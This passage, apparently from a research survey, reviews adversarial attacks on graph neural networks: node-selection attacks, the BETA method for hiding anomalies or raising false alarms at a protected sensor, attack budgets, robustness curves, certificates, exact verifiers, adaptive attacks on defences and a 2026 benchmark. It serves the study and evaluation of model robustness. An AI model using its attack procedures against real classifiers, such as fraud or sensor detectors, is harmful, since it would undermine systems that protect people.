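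Σ_{i∈S} B_ji > θ_j, where B = M^L.

The threshold θ_j is node j's margin divided by the amount by which the feature change would favour the rival class if it reached j at full weight. If the margin is 0.6 and this amount is 3, the threshold is 0.2, so the chosen nodes need a combined influence of more than 0.2 on node j.

In the model, the chosen nodes influence the others directly. A misclassified node puts no extra pressure on its neighbours, so misclassification doesn't spread the way a failure does in a power grid. Every chosen node gets the same feature change, so they all push node j towards the same classes. This avoids the problem of rival classes, where changes that support different classes don't add up.

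Finding the best set is NP-hard even if the attacker knows every threshold, and here the attacker knows none of them. Ma, Deng and Mei therefore treated the thresholds as random. If F_j(x) is the probability that θ_j is below x, the expected number of errors is

Σ_j F_j( Σ_{i∈S} B_ji ).

This is submodular if each F_j is concave for positive x, which means that large positive thresholds are no more common than small ones. Each equal increase in influence on a node then raises the chance of an error by no more than the previous increase did. A greedy attacker is therefore guaranteed at least 63% of the largest possible increase in expected errors.

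The condition is plausible but not certain. When the researchers trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times and plotted the thresholds of randomly selected nodes, larger positive thresholds were rarer in most cases. A node that the model always classifies by a wide margin would break the condition, because its thresholds would cluster well above zero and the first small amounts of influence would have little effect.

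The simplest version, InfMax-Unif, assumes that thresholds are uniformly distributed up to a limit a. The attacker then maximises

Σ_j min( Σ_{i∈S} B_ji, a ),

so influence on a node counts only up to a, which the researchers set at 0.01. Suppose one candidate has an influence of 0.03 on a single node, and another has 0.01 on each of two nodes. The first has more influence in total, but the second scores higher (0.02 compared with 0.01). Without the cap, InfMax-Unif becomes RWCS. The scores then simply add up, so the best set of each size contains the best smaller ones. With the cap, two good candidates can overlap, and strict nesting can fail.

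A second version, InfMax-Norm, assumes a normal distribution instead. Both versions beat all earlier methods in 15 of 18 tests. The better version usually lowered accuracy by only one or two points more than GC-RWCS did, and at most by 5.2 points more. The feature change came from 20 separately trained GCNs, so this attacker had no access to the model under attack.

### Different changes for each node

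*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker change different features at each node. The attacker trains a surrogate like Nettack's, in which every feature change has a fixed effect on each nearby node. For each candidate node, GAIM finds which nearby nodes it could make the surrogate misclassify, and as which class. The candidate's score is the largest number of nodes it could push into any one class, because changes that favour different classes could undermine each other. Once a node has counted towards one candidate's score, it can't count towards another's.

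This scoring rule counts only the errors that a candidate can cause by itself. GAIM therefore cannot account for a node that the model would misclassify only if two candidates changed together, whereas the threshold model allows such combinations.

GAIM did the most damage in eight of nine tests on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. But Yang and colleagues got very different results for InfMax-Unif than its inventors had. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN in the 2021 and 2024 experiments:

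| Node choice | Cora, 2021 | Cora, 2024 | Pubmed, 2021 | Pubmed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.5% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 85.0% |
| Random | 77.6% | 82.6% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| Most links | 73.4% | 80.0% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| InfMax-Unif | 68.8% | 83.5% | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| GAIM | | 67.6% | | 61.1% |

In the 2024 experiments, InfMax-Unif did less damage than a random choice on both networks, even though Yang and colleagues used its original settings. The reason is unclear. GAIM's lead over InfMax-Unif on Cora is 16 points using the 2024 result for InfMax-Unif, but only about one point using the 2021 result.

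Much of GAIM's strength also comes from the feature changes rather than the choice of nodes. When Yang and colleagues used one shared feature change for all nodes, GAIM lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 77.7% instead of 67.4%. Choosing the nodes with the most links, also with a shared change, lowered it to 80.0%.

### Reaching a protected sensor

The attacks above aim to cause as many errors as possible anywhere in the graph. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) considers a single target sensor whose readings the attacker can't alter, such as the one on a main water valve. The GNN predicts each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of that sensor and related ones, and raises an alarm if the actual reading is too far from the prediction. The attacker wants to hide a real anomaly or trigger a false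 alarm at the target by altering the readings of a few other sensors.

Their attack, BETA, works in three steps:

1. Train a surrogate of the detector, and use a tool for explaining GNNs to find the links that matter most to the prediction for the target.
2. If these links involve more sensors than the budget allows, keep those with the highest eigenvector centrality.
3. Adjust the readings of the chosen sensors by gradient steps, within a tenth of their normal range.

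By altering five sensors, BETA lowered one detector's average F1 score over three datasets from 0.87 to 0.37, and another's from 0.88 to 0.52. (The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of anomalies that the detector finds, and has a maximum of 1.) On a network of 41 air-quality sensors in California, altering six sensors did almost as much damage to the first detector as altering every sensor except the target.

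The choice of sensors mattered more than the way the attacker altered them. On the air-quality data, the first detector was right about the target 65.6% of the time under a version of Nettack that only changes features. Combining Nettack's choice of sensors with BETA's adjustments lowered this to 61.4%, while combining BETA's choice of sensors with Nettack's adjustments lowered it to 38.5%. The complete BETA attack lowered it to 30.3%.

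Centrality contributed less than the explanation tool. When Xaviar and Ardakanian chose three sensors by eigenvector centrality alone, 44.6% of the decisions were still correct. When they applied it only to sensors that the tool had already picked out, that fell to 30.3%. Replacing eigenvector centrality with other measures in that second step gave results between 34.7% and 40.0%. Centrality would be expected to contribute less when there is a single target, because a node can be central to the whole network and still have little influence on the one prediction the attacker cares about.

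### Hubs and nodes with few links

Starting with hubs, the nodes with the most links, is usually a good way to break a network apart, because removing a hub removes all its links at once. Hubs are also useful for spreading a feature change, which helps explain why choosing nodes by their number of links worked fairly well in the experiments on node choice. But a node with few links is generally a better choice as a false neighbour for a single target.

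Both preferences follow from the weight 1/√(d_u d_v) that a GCN gives to a neighbour. Suppose each neighbour of a node has three links, so that its d is 4. The table compares an ordinary node with a hub in a one-layer GCN:

| Links | Weight in each neighbour's sum | Total weight over all neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 4.95 |

The hub has more influence in total, but the ordinary node has five times as much influence on any one neighbour. A node's total influence grows roughly with the square root of its number of links, while its influence on each neighbour shrinks by the same factor.

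The false neighbours in Fang and colleagues' attacks fit this pattern. They average 1.7 to 1.9 links on Cora, where the mean for all nodes is 4.1, and about 1.2 on Pubmed, where it is 4.5. However, the noise score favours such nodes from the start.

*Structack* (Hussain, 2021) provides better evidence. It considers an attacker with no information about features or labels. The most effective approach was to link pairs of nodes with low similarity and, "surprisingly", low centrality. The degree weighting makes this less surprising, because a new link affects the nodes at both ends and its weight is greatest when neither has many other links.

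Hussain found that such an attack can come close to attacks that also use features and labels, with less computation. But it may still be far from the most damaging attack possible. *EvA* reports that even gradient-based attacks end up far from the optimum, so a rule of thumb that only approaches their performance would too. NGA, which does no search, also did worse than Fang and colleagues' beam search in every test.

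### Positions at the edge of the graph

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a node's place in a network in more detail than its number of links does. There are 30 ways to connect two to five nodes, and these small patterns contain 73 distinct positions, called orbits. GOttack counts how often each node occupies each orbit and records the node's two most common orbits.

Alom and colleagues focused on nodes for which these are orbits 15 and 18. Orbit 15 is the end of a chain of five nodes, and orbit 18 is an end node of a branched pattern, three links from another end. Nodes in these positions tend to lie on the periphery of the graph. A link to one of them connects the target to a remote region, where nodes are more likely to belong to other classes. GOttack considers only these nodes, about 23% of the total, as the other end of a flip, then chooses among them with Nettack's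 surrogate.

Alom and colleagues arrived at these orbits by examining the choices of existing attacks. The table shows how often Nettack chose such nodes for its first and second flips:

| Network | Share of all nodes | Share of first flips | Share of second flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| Pubmed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
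| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

They describe this as a universal strategy, but the preference is clear on only three of the five networks. On Pubmed, Nettack's second flip involved such nodes less often than a random choice would have. The positions may also matter less than they seem to, because nodes at the ends of chains usually have few links, so the degree weighting could explain part of the pattern. Comparing nodes with the same number of links but different positions would separate the two effects.

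GOttack's results are similar to those of its rivals. With one flip, its misclassification rate averages 45.9% over five networks and three models, compared with 46.3% for SGA, 44.8% for Nettack and 13.2% for random flips. The overall rates that Alom and colleagues report, 52.1% for GOttack and 47.0% for Nettack, are the medians. With budgets from one to five flips, GOttack averages 58%, and SGA and PRBCD average 57%.

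The main benefit is speed. Finding the orbits on Cora takes only 0.17 seconds, and GOttack took 48 seconds in total, compared with 60 for Nettack. On BlogCatalog, which has many more links, GOttack took 512 seconds and Nettack took 917, but on Pubmed GOttack was slightly slower. If an attacker can discard three quarters of the candidates without weakening the attack, the time saved could be used to test combinations of flips.

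### Connectivity and the graph's spectrum

Network scientists often measure how well connected a graph is by its spectrum, the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix. This matrix has each node's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every pair of linked nodes. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The second smallest, λ₂, is also zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and it is small if only a few links hold the graph together. For four nodes in a line, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Linking the two ends makes a ring, with eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4.

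*Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) attacks GNNs by looking for the edge changes that alter the graph's eigenvalues most. A graph convolution can be described as a filter that strengthens some patterns of features across the graph and weakens others, by amounts that depend on the eigenvalues. The paper also cites theoretical work that links the eigenvalues to the gap between a GCN's training error and its error on new data. One estimate of this gap grows as the largest eigenvalue rises, and another grows as λ₂ falls.

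These results don't show that a larger change in the spectrum does more harm. In the example with four nodes, the new link raises λ₂ considerably, which improves the second estimate. The eigenvalues also contain no information about classes. Closing the ring changes them by the same amount whether or not the two end nodes share a class, even though a link within a class usually helps a GCN and a link between classes usually harms it.

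A spectral attack is also hard to aim at one node, because the eigenvalues describe the graph as a whole. *Coupled-Space Attacks against Random-Walk-based Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes spectral methods as more effective than gradient-based ones, but suitable only for untargeted attacks.

Connectivity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a single link joins a group of papers on neural networks to a group on genetic algorithms. Removing that link splits the network in two, which is the goal of dismantling, but it would probably make a GCN slightly more accurate, because the link mixed information from two classes. Adding more links between the groups would make the network harder to break up and the papers harder to classify. Attacks on GNNs rely mainly on such additions, and adding a link can never disconnect a graph. A good method for finding the links that hold a network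 together may therefore be of little use for finding links that would mislead a classifier.

### A risk graph for a GNN

The risk graph records how often substations appear together in strong attacks on a power grid. Building one requires only a list of strong attacks, whatever kind of damage they do, so it doesn't depend on connectivity in this way. The attacks based on random walks, influence and orbits don't use a risk graph. Neither do Fang and colleagues, although they cite the journal version of the power-grid study.

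Their results for node 422 are enough to build a small risk graph. The ten best pairs and ten best triples serve as the strong attacks, and the false neighbours replace the substations. Nodes 1669 and 2167 appear together in one pair and four triples, so the link between them has a weight of 1 + 4/3 = 2.33, the highest in the graph. The three nodes whose links have the largest total weight are 1669, 2167 and 2259, which are also the best triple. The risk graph therefore identifies both the best pair and the best triple, but so does ranking the false neighbours by the damage each does alone.

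A risk graph is also less convenient for targeted attacks on a GNN than it was for the power grid, where a single graph covered every attack because the damage was always to the whole grid. The best false neighbours for one target may be useless for a target of a different class, so the attacker might need a separate graph for each class or even each target. Finding the strong attacks for each graph would take more work than a single attack.

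It could be more useful for a global attack, where the attacker could run a search such as EvA many times and record which flips appear together. A risk graph would leave two nodes from the same ring unlinked, because they never appear together in a best pair. Counting how often each flip appears would miss this, as the example with two separate rings showed.

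## Attack budgets and the measurement of robustness

An attacker who can change any number of links can make an ordinary GNN misclassify almost any node. A model is therefore robust only up to some budget, and the choice of budget can determine which nodes and models look robust.

### Kinds of budget

The simplest budget is a fixed number of edge flips per target. Another common choice is the target's degree, which lets the attacker add as many false neighbours as the target has real ones. A global attacker's budget is usually a fraction of the number of edges in the graph. Cora has 5,278 edges, so a budget of 5% allows 263 flips. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that the attacker can place these flips anywhere in the graph.

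A local limit prevents the attacker from using too many of them on one node. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* describes its LRBCD attack as the first global attack that can respect such limits. The table shows how many flips different rules allow at two papers in Cora:

| Budget | Paper with 2 links | Paper with 40 links |
|---|---|---|
| Five flips per target | 5 | 5 |
| The target's degree | 2 | 40 |
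| 5% of all edges | Up to 263 | Up to 263 |
| 5% of all edges, but at most half of each node's degree | 1 | 20 |

Five flips are more than enough to replace both links of the first paper, but they barely affect the second. A budget equal to each paper's degree treats the two more evenly.

The attacker may also have to preserve some statistic of the graph, as in Nettack's test on the degree distribution. Such a test can be easy to satisfy. If an attacker replaces the links A–B and C–D with A–D and C–B, all four nodes keep the same number of links. Gosch and colleagues note that an attacker could rewire the whole graph this way without changing the degree distribution.

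*Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks* (Heijmans, 2026) uses a different statistic for payment networks, in which two accounts can have many separate payments between them. The attack redirects payments to other accounts, and its loss function penalizes changes in how often short cycles occur, in which money passes through several accounts and returns to the first. Swapping the ends of links usually changes the number of such cycles, so cycle counts can reveal some rewiring that a degree test misses. But a count for the whole network can stay the same while one account's neighbourhood changes completely.

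### One fraction for the whole graph

A budget of 5% sounds small because it would change only a twentieth of each node's links if the attacker spread it evenly. An attacker has no reason to do that. Replacing all the links of a node with two links takes four flips, two to remove the old links and two to add new ones. The table shows how many neighbourhoods 263 flips could replace completely, if no flip involves two of the chosen nodes:

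| Links per chosen node | Flips per node | Neighbourhoods replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 131 |
| 2 | 4 | 65 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 20 | 40 | 6 |

Most nodes in real networks have few links, so the first rows matter most. The attacker often needs even fewer flips, because adding one or two false neighbours may change the model's prediction even if the attacker removes no links.

### Changes that alter the true class

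If an attacker replaces a node's whole neighbourhood, a change in the model's answer may be correct. A person can check that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a large graph this way, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs for which they could calculate the correct answer.

Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, so a node had about as many same-class and different-class links as a node in Cora. The features came from two overlapping normal distributions, one for each class. The distance K between their centres, in standard deviations, determines how well the features separate the classes.

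Gosch and colleagues then added a new node and linked it to extra nodes of the other class. A Bayes classifier, which knows the probabilities behind the graph and makes the best possible prediction, showed whether the node's most likely class had changed. The table gives the share of nodes for which it had:

| Links added | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
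| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| The node's degree | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| The node's degree plus two | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

A classifier using only the features could reach at most 68.4% accuracy for K = 1 and 99.3% for K = 5. Links therefore matter a lot when K = 1 and hardly at all when K = 5.

The very high figure at Nettack's usual budget, the degree plus two, follows from the probabilities. Each link to a node of one class multiplies the odds of that class over the other by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Suppose a node has d links, all to its own class, and the attacker adds d + 2 links to the other class. The first d cancel the original links, and the remaining two favour the wrong class by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. When K = 1, the node's own features rarely outweigh that.

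These results concern the label that the graph suggests for a node, which can differ from the node's true label. Adding false citations to a paper on neural networks doesn't change its subject, and a fraudster who trades with honest customers is still a fraudster. But after such changes, even the best classifier for unaltered graphs would misclassify the node. A defence would have to recognise that some of the links are false.

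A model can also keep its old answer after the most likely class has changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness, and ordinary tests count it as a success. They allowed as many flips as the target had links and set K to 0.5. When the attack added false neighbours with features similar to the target's, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share was 11.4%. The share is lower because strong attacks often change the model's answer before the most likely class changes. Under strong attacks, the models' ranking was also the same with or without correcting for over-robustness, whereas under weak attacks the correction could change it.

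### Success rates, curves and areas

Most studies report the attack success rate at one budget or a few. This can be misleading because the order of two results may reverse as the budget grows. Ngo and colleagues compared networks in which linked nodes mostly share a class with heterophilic networks, in which they often don't. With one flip, undefended models appeared more fragile on heterophilic networks, where attacks made them misclassify an average of 34.0% of targets, compared with 27.8% on the other networks. With five flips, they appeared less fragile on heterophilic networks, where the average was 46.9%, compared with 52.2% on the others.

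A robustness curve avoids this problem by showing the accuracy at every budget. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* runs several attacks at each budget and reports the lowest resulting accuracy. It also counts attacks from smaller budgets, since an attacker doesn't have to use every flip. The resulting curve, called an envelope, therefore never rises as the budget grows.

The area under the curve condenses it into one number. For a global attack, the area depends on where the curve stops, and there is no obvious largest budget. The researchers stopped where the accuracy fell to that of a model that ignores the links. Beyond that point, discarding the altered graph would be a better defence. If c(b) is the accuracy at budget b, a₀ is the accuracy without the graph, and b₀ is the budget where the two meet, the area is

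∫₀^{b₀} (c(b) − a₀) db.

They then rescaled the area under the curve so that a model that ignores the links scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. Suppose the accuracy without links is 62%. If a GNN's accuracy falls steadily from 82% to 62% as the budget rises to 10% of the edges, the area before rescaling is ½ × 20 × 10 = 100. A model that stays at 72% up to the same budget and then collapses has the same area, although it is much worse without an attack and much better just below a budget of 10%. The area is useful for ranking many models, but only the curve shows differences like these.

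### The smallest budget for each node

A fixed budget also doesn't show how many flips each attack needed. If five flips change a node's label, one may have been enough. In *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023) therefore measured each node's robustness by the smallest number of flips that makes the model misclassify it.

Their attack, MiBTack, adapts the projected-gradient attack so that the budget changes during the search:

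1. Start with no flips. Test a small step towards each wrong class, and begin with the class for which the step lowers the margin most.
2. Adjust the values of all possible flips by a gradient step, then keep only as many flips as the current budget allows.
3. Turn these into whole flips and check the model's answer.
4. If the answer is wrong, lower the budget by at least one. If it is still right, raise the budget by at least one.
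5. Return to step 2. The search repeatedly crosses the point where the label changes, with smaller and smaller adjustments.

Zhang and colleagues compared MiBTack with greedy attacks that added flips until the label changed. On a GCN, all three attacks in the table made the model misclassify all 250 targets. The table gives the total number of flips they used:

| Network | Fast gradient attack | Nettack | MiBTack |
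|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 384 | 357 | 330 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 438 | 444 |
| PolBlogs | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,961 |
| Pubmed | 357 | 354 | 348 |

MiBTack needed an average of 1.3 flips per target on Cora and Nettack needed 1.4, so a better combination of flips could help only a little. The gap was larger on APPNP, a GNN that gives more weight to a node's own features, where MiBTack used 507 flips on Cora and Nettack used 679. But Nettack's simplified surrogate, rather than its greedy search, may explain the difference.

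The test also showed that a budget equal to the target's degree is far larger than needed for some targets and too small for others. On the GCN on Cora, the ordinary projected-gradient attack and PRBCD each used more than 760 flips under that rule, over twice as many as MiBTack, yet each left a few targets correctly classified.

### Bounds from attacks and certificates

MiBTack finds a small successful attack, but it can't show that no smaller one exists. If an attack on a node succeeds with k flips, the minimum needed is at most k. If it fails, the minimum could still be k or less, because a better attack might succeed with the same budget.

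A lower bound requires a robustness certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a given budget changes the prediction. If a certificate covers budgets up to c, then

c < m ≤ k.

If an attack succeeds with five flips and a certificate rules out success with two or fewer, the smallest number of flips that can succeed is three, four or five. A stronger attack can narrow this range from above, or a better proof from below. Attacks also give an upper bound on the robustness curve at each budget, and certificates give a lower bound.

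Many certificates understate robustness because they rely on bounds that are easy to compute. Suppose a model adds the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from a node's five neighbours, and the attacker can delete two links. The sum can't fall below 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In the next layer, a simple method might combine the lowest possible value at one node with the lowest at another, even if no single attack could produce both. The method may then fail to certify a node that is robust.

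### Exact verification

An exact verifier searches until it finds a successful attack or proves that none exists. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) introduced one called GNNev. It represents each possible flip by a yes-or-no variable and the model's calculations by equations. A general-purpose solver then searches for flips within the budget that make another class score at least as high as the predicted one.

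GNNev starts with only the last layer and lets the values from earlier layers vary freely within computed bounds. If no attack works even with this extra freedom, the prediction is robust and GNNev doesn't need to check the earlier layers. Otherwise, it adds the preceding layer and tries again. Once it has included every layer, the answer is exact.

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, replaced the general-purpose solver with quick checks designed for GNNs. Their verifier, Roblight, works as follows:

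1. Mark every link that the attacker could change as undecided.
2. Run the model with all the undecided links in their original state. If the answer is wrong, stop, because this is a successful attack.
3. Compute bounds on the score of each class over all the ways to settle the undecided links. If the predicted class wins in every case, this branch contains no successful attack.
4. Otherwise, pick an undecided link near the target. Examine the case where the attacker changes it, which uses one flip, and the case where the attacker leaves it alone. Repeat from step 2 for each.

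In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every undecided link, but the bounds usually eliminate most of them early. Lu and colleagues tested Roblight on Cora with a four-layer GNN that adds up the values of a node's neighbours. The attacker could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 links, which made 10,832 problems. With a limit of five minutes per problem, Roblight solved 10,826, taking an average of 0.2 seconds for each, and GNNev solved 8,122, taking an average of 23 seconds.

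The table summarises the tests that each verifier's developers ran on it in the paper that introduced it:

| Verifier | Layers | Graphs | Changes | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNev | 2 or 3 | Cora, Citeseer, Amazon (11,944 nodes) and Yelp (45,954 nodes) | Deletions, or additions from a short list | 50 on Cora |
| Roblight, for nodes | 4 | Cora, Citeseer and three graphs with 183 to 251 nodes | Deletions | 10 |
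| Roblight, for whole graphs | 4 | Two collections averaging 18 and 33 nodes per graph | Additions and deletions | 5 |

The size of the whole graph matters less than it seems, because only nodes within a few hops can affect a prediction. For Amazon and Yelp, Liu and colleagues chose 1,000 test nodes with at most 200 others within range. The budget of 50 is also less demanding than it sounds. In their Cora tests, where the attacker had to make one specified rival class win, it changed no more predictions than a budget of 10.

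Lu and colleagues also used Roblight to find the exact smallest number of deletions for almost every paper in Cora, using the same model:

| Deletions needed | Papers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 580 |
| 2 | 349 |
| 3 | 172 |
| 4 | 94 |
| 5 or more | 49 |
| No number is enough | 1,447 |
| Unsolved after ten minutes | 17 |

These numbers give an almost exact robustness curve. One deletion can change 21% of the predictions, two can change 34%, three 41% and four 44%. The unsolved papers could add at most 0.6 percentage points to any of these figures. More than half of the predictions stay the same however many links the attacker deletes, partly because some papers have no incoming links to delete.

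Comparing these values with the number of deletions that a greedy attack needs would show how often greedy search misses the smallest attack. But most attacks on GNNs mainly add links, and exact verification is much harder for additions because there are so many candidates. A paper in Cora has about four links on average and about 2,700 possible new ones. Liu and colleagues allowed only one possible new link per node in their tests of additions, and found that allowing more slows GNNev considerably. For the usual attacks on a large graph, a gap therefore remains between the smallest attack found and the largest budget proven safe.

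### A whole curve from one greedy attack

A greedy attack with a budget of ten flips also produces an attack for every smaller budget, because the attacker can stop early. One run therefore gives the whole robustness curve. PRBCD and EvA need a new run for each budget, since their larger attacks may not contain their smaller ones.

The greedy curve is accurate if the best attacks form a chain and the attacker scores the flips correctly. If they don't form a chain, it is too high at some budgets, and the model looks more robust than it is. In the earlier example with links a, b and c, a is the best single link and b and c are the best pair. Suppose the target's margin starts at 7.5 and all three links together lower it by 9:

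| Links added | Margin after the greedy attack | Margin after the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The greedy attacker needs three links to change the label, although two are enough. If a tenth of all targets were like this one, the greedy curve would overstate the accuracy at a budget of two by ten percentage points and be correct at the other budgets. An evaluation at budgets of only one and three would not reveal the error.

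For some global attacks, no single chain gives the correct curve. In the 20-node grid example from Bienkowski and colleagues, the chain that starts with the columns gives an accuracy of 20% after five flips, when the true figure is zero. The chain that starts with the rows gives 60% after two flips, when the true figure is 50%.

An envelope, which takes the better of the two chains at each budget, can correct this. It gives 5, 10, 12, 16 and 20 misclassified nodes for one to five flips, the best possible result at each budget. A few different greedy attacks may therefore be enough to measure a curve accurately, even if the best attacks aren't nested. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used envelopes that combined greedy attacks with joint ones.

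Their results suggest that greedy curves are more reliable for single targets than for global attacks. For single targets, their most effective attack was a greedy one that tried every possible flip on the actual model at each step, and the projected-gradient attack rarely beat it. For global evasion attacks, the projected-gradient attack was usually the strongest. However, the single-target result compares the greedy attack only with other imperfect searches, and they could all miss the same strong combination of flips.

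### Defences against the wrong attack

Testing a defence with an attack designed for another model can cause a much larger error. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorts 49 published defences into categories and selects seven, usually the most cited in each category. Many earlier evaluations planned an attack on an ordinary GCN and then applied the same flips to the defended model. The paper instead designs adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account.

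Jaccard-GCN is a simple example. It removes links between nodes with dissimilar features before the GCN runs, because attacks tend to add such links. An attacker who doesn't know about this filter wastes most of the budget on links that the defence will delete. An adaptive attacker considers only links between nodes similar enough to pass the filter. The researchers needed about half an hour to build a first working version of this attack.

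The researchers spent three days on SVD-GCN, a defense that reduces the graph to its main patterns. This filters out many of the attacker's edge flips and makes the gradients unreliable. The researchers estimated how much of each flip would remain after this step and weighted the flips accordingly. On Cora-ML, the resulting attack lowered accuracy to below 24% by changing only 2% of the edges.

Adaptive attacks reduced the area scores of the seven defences by 40% on average. Almost half did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust as it. GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept an advantage in some settings, as did a method that replaces the average over neighbours with a form of median.

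The most effective changes also depended on the defence. Adding links to nodes that already had many worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, whereas attacks on an ordinary GCN tend to add them to nodes with few. Deleting links was unusually effective against three other defences. Patterns in the strongest attacks on one model may therefore not hold for another.

### Models that remember the clean graph

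Even a strong attack can give a misleading result if the model was trained on a graph that includes the test nodes. In the transductive setting, which is common in this field, the whole graph is available during training and only the test nodes' labels are hidden. The attacker changes the links after training.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* shows that this setting has a trivial solution. A model could store its predictions for the clean graph and return them regardless of the attack. Its accuracy would be the same at every budget, but the stored predictions would be useless for a new paper or account, and the model would not have learned to resist false links.

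This is a particular problem for adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacked graphs to become more robust, because memorising the clean graph can look like success. The paper recommends the inductive setting instead, where the test nodes are absent during training. Adversarial training still made flexible GNNs substantially more robust there. The choice of setting can also affect comparisons between attacks, as it did for EvA and PRBCD.

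### The May 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues compared seven attacks and eight defences on six networks, in more than 453,000 experiments. They split each network into training, validation and test nodes in five random ways and ran three tests on each split. They first tuned every model on the validation nodes, as a company would before using it. Tuning changed the results of one attack on one model by an average of 15 percentage points.

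Many studies choose targets by Nettack's original method, using ten nodes with large margins, ten with small margins and 20 random ones. Ngo and colleagues instead used ten nodes in each of five groups: the most links, the fewest links, the largest margins, the smallest margins and a random selection. Their attackers had one to five flips per target and didn't know which model or defence they faced.

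One of the seven attacks was a simple baseline that chooses links by the degrees and features of the nodes, without gradients or a surrogate. The table gives average ranks on undefended models, where 1 is the strongest attack and 7 the weakest:

| Attack | Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed | Chameleon and Squirrel (heterophilic) |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.64 | 5.48 |
| Fast gradient attack | 3.10 | 1.92 |
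| Simple baseline | 6.27 | 2.33 |

Nettack, the oldest of the attacks, was the strongest on the three citation networks but one of the weakest on heterophilic networks. With one flip in the evasion setting on Squirrel, it made a GCN misclassify only 1.9% of targets, while PRBCD reached 69.9%. On Ogbn-Arxiv, only SGA, PRBCD and the baseline finished within the 120-hour limit. SGA was the strongest of the three, making a GCN misclassify 58.7% of targets after five flips, compared with 39.3% for PRBCD and 36.7% for the baseline.

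The best defence on the citation networks was GNNGuard, which filters out links between dissimilar nodes. With one flip, attackers made it misclassify an average of 5.0% of targets in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning. But these attacks weren't adaptive, so the benchmark only shows how well GNNGuard works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. In the earlier study of seven defences, GNNGuard wasn't among those that kept an advantage against attacks designed for them.

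On Chameleon, GNNGuard removed every link in the graph, and no attack succeeded. The success rate alone would make this look like a perfect defence, but the relative area used in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* would be about zero, because a GNN without links is no better than a model that ignores them.

The benchmark's evasion results also come from the transductive setting, so memorisation may affect them. Its poisoning results don't have this problem because the model trains on the altered graph.

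Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many links were much harder to attack, and concluded that studies with few such targets overstate how fragile GNNs are. On the citation networks, attackers made undefended models misclassify only 5% to 28% of these nodes. But how much harder they are to attack depends partly on the budget. Five flips can add more neighbours than a node with three links already has, but they enlarge the neighbourhood of a node with 100 links by at most 5%. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, the number of flips needed to change a node's label was usually proportional to its number of links, so a budget that scaled with that number would remove much of the difference.
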